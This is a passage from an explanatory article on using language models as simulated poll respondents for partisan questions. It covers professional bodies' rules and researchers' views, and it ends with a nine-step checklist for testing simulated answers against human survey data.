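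One clear advantage of language models is that they need no earlier answers to a question. When Wei and Zhu predicted how people rate their own health, GPT-5-mini did about as well as a conventional model trained on nearly 1,000 people, and clearly better than one trained on 100. That could be valuable for a new question. But Gemini's answers had a weight of zero on the presidential vote and most of the Gaza items, so human respondents would have to supply all the information for those. Ye and Yoganarasimhan designed their method to take such differences into account when dividing a limited number of human answers among questions in advance.

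Every version of this method still needs real people, and none can repair a biased human sample. If Republicans who distrust pollsters refuse to take part, the correction will be based on an unrepresentative group of Republicans.

### Whether a simulated answer is an opinion

Some pollsters reject simulated respondents for reasons that better models wouldn't change. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), Courtney Kennedy, who leads the centre's work on methods, explains that Pew interviews only real people, partly because it and others have found errors in simulated answers and partly because polls give the public a voice. Kennedy accepts that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but maintains that the point of polling is to ask people themselves.

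AAPOR, the main professional body for American pollsters, takes a similar view in its rules but doesn't ban the practice. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) defines respondents as human beings, and under it members may not call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". They must disclose how they generated simulated answers, and if a sample mixes human and simulated respondents, they must make clear that not all participants were human. 50+1 (2026), a poll aggregator, goes further and excludes synthetic polls from its collection. One of its examples is a "poll" by the company Aaru, which questioned computer agents instead of people.

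Rothschild and colleagues rate simulated respondents as the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys, especially when they fully replace people. They also state as fact that models do badly on emotionally charged topics because developers tune them to avoid controversial positions. The evidence for that is much weaker than their wording suggests. A pollster who believed this might switch to an "uncensored" model and expect the problem to go away, but in the Taiwan study two of the three models gave more uniform answers once their refusals were gone.

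Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. A forecast concerns something that will happen, such as the count of ballots, and can be made without interviewing voters, by using economic growth and the president's approval rating if they predict well. A measurement has to be tied to something that exists, and Recht doubts that anyone has a satisfactory account of what public opinion is. Recht considers language models excellent at prediction, citing a new study in which they forecast the results of randomized trials surprisingly well, and thinks the dispute among researchers is really about measurement.

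This distinction is useful for partisan questions. Researchers can check simulated votes against an election result, but no election reveals how many Republicans support a particular climate rule. They can instead try to predict the result of a human survey, as most of the comparisons do, but someone still has to run that survey. The distinction is not entirely sharp, though, because pollsters also use predictive models to adjust their raw results, as Recht points out.

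Campaigns are less interested in what public opinion is than in what to do about it. Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, accepts simulated focus groups for some of those decisions, as Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, reports. Novelli rules them out for learning how voters understand politics, since they miss the silences and embarrassment of a real conversation. A party may use them to test a message or a position, depending on two further conditions:

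- **The risk of the decision.** Internal brainstorming is fine, but a choice such as whether to enter an alliance is not.
- **The closeness to real voters.** A persona that a chatbot invents is the weakest basis. Novelli prefers a population that matches the real distribution of traits to digital twins of individuals, which raise legal problems.

These conditions are sensible, but they may be too lenient for partisan messages. Novelli acknowledges that models imitate average people well and outliers badly. A message meant to win over the other party's doubters must be tested on doubters, and a sample that answers along party lines has none, however well its traits match the population's. The digital-twin experiment also gives little reason to think that twins would solve this problem.

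Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, tells Karpas that politicians might take their idea of the public from AI and repeat it back to the public. If the simulated respondents always answer along party lines, that idea would leave out people who disagree with their own party.

### Checks for a partisan question

Chen and colleagues recommend testing simulated respondents against human data before relying on them, and scoring the match separately for individuals, groups and the whole sample. For a partisan question, the following checks would catch most of the failures described so far.

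1. Put the question to real people and record their party. About 200 from each party is enough to expose party-line answers. If 80% of real Democrats support a policy, the margin of error is about 6 points, and a unanimous simulated party misses by 20.
2. Count missing and unusable answers separately for each party. When Chen and colleagues asked for probabilities, the smaller Llama model gave unusable replies to 85% of the World Values Survey prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 40%.
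3. Compare the shares within each party. Include some questions on which both parties lean the same way, and don't rely on presidential approval.
4. Collect the answers as percentages as well as single choices. If the disagreement returns, the single-choice format was hiding it.
5. Reverse the order of the options. This changed about 10% of the Claude models' answers on the GSS, compared with 1 to 3% when Chen and colleagues simply ran the same prompt again.
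6. Compare the model's accuracy with that of giving everyone their party's most common answer. A model that can't beat this adds nothing about individuals.
7. Calculate the correlation between simulated and real answers within each party. If it is close to zero, leave the simulated answers out of any estimate for that party.
8. If the study concerns links between opinions, compare those correlations with the human ones too.
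9. Record the exact model version, and repeat the human comparison whenever the model, the prompt or the political situation changes.
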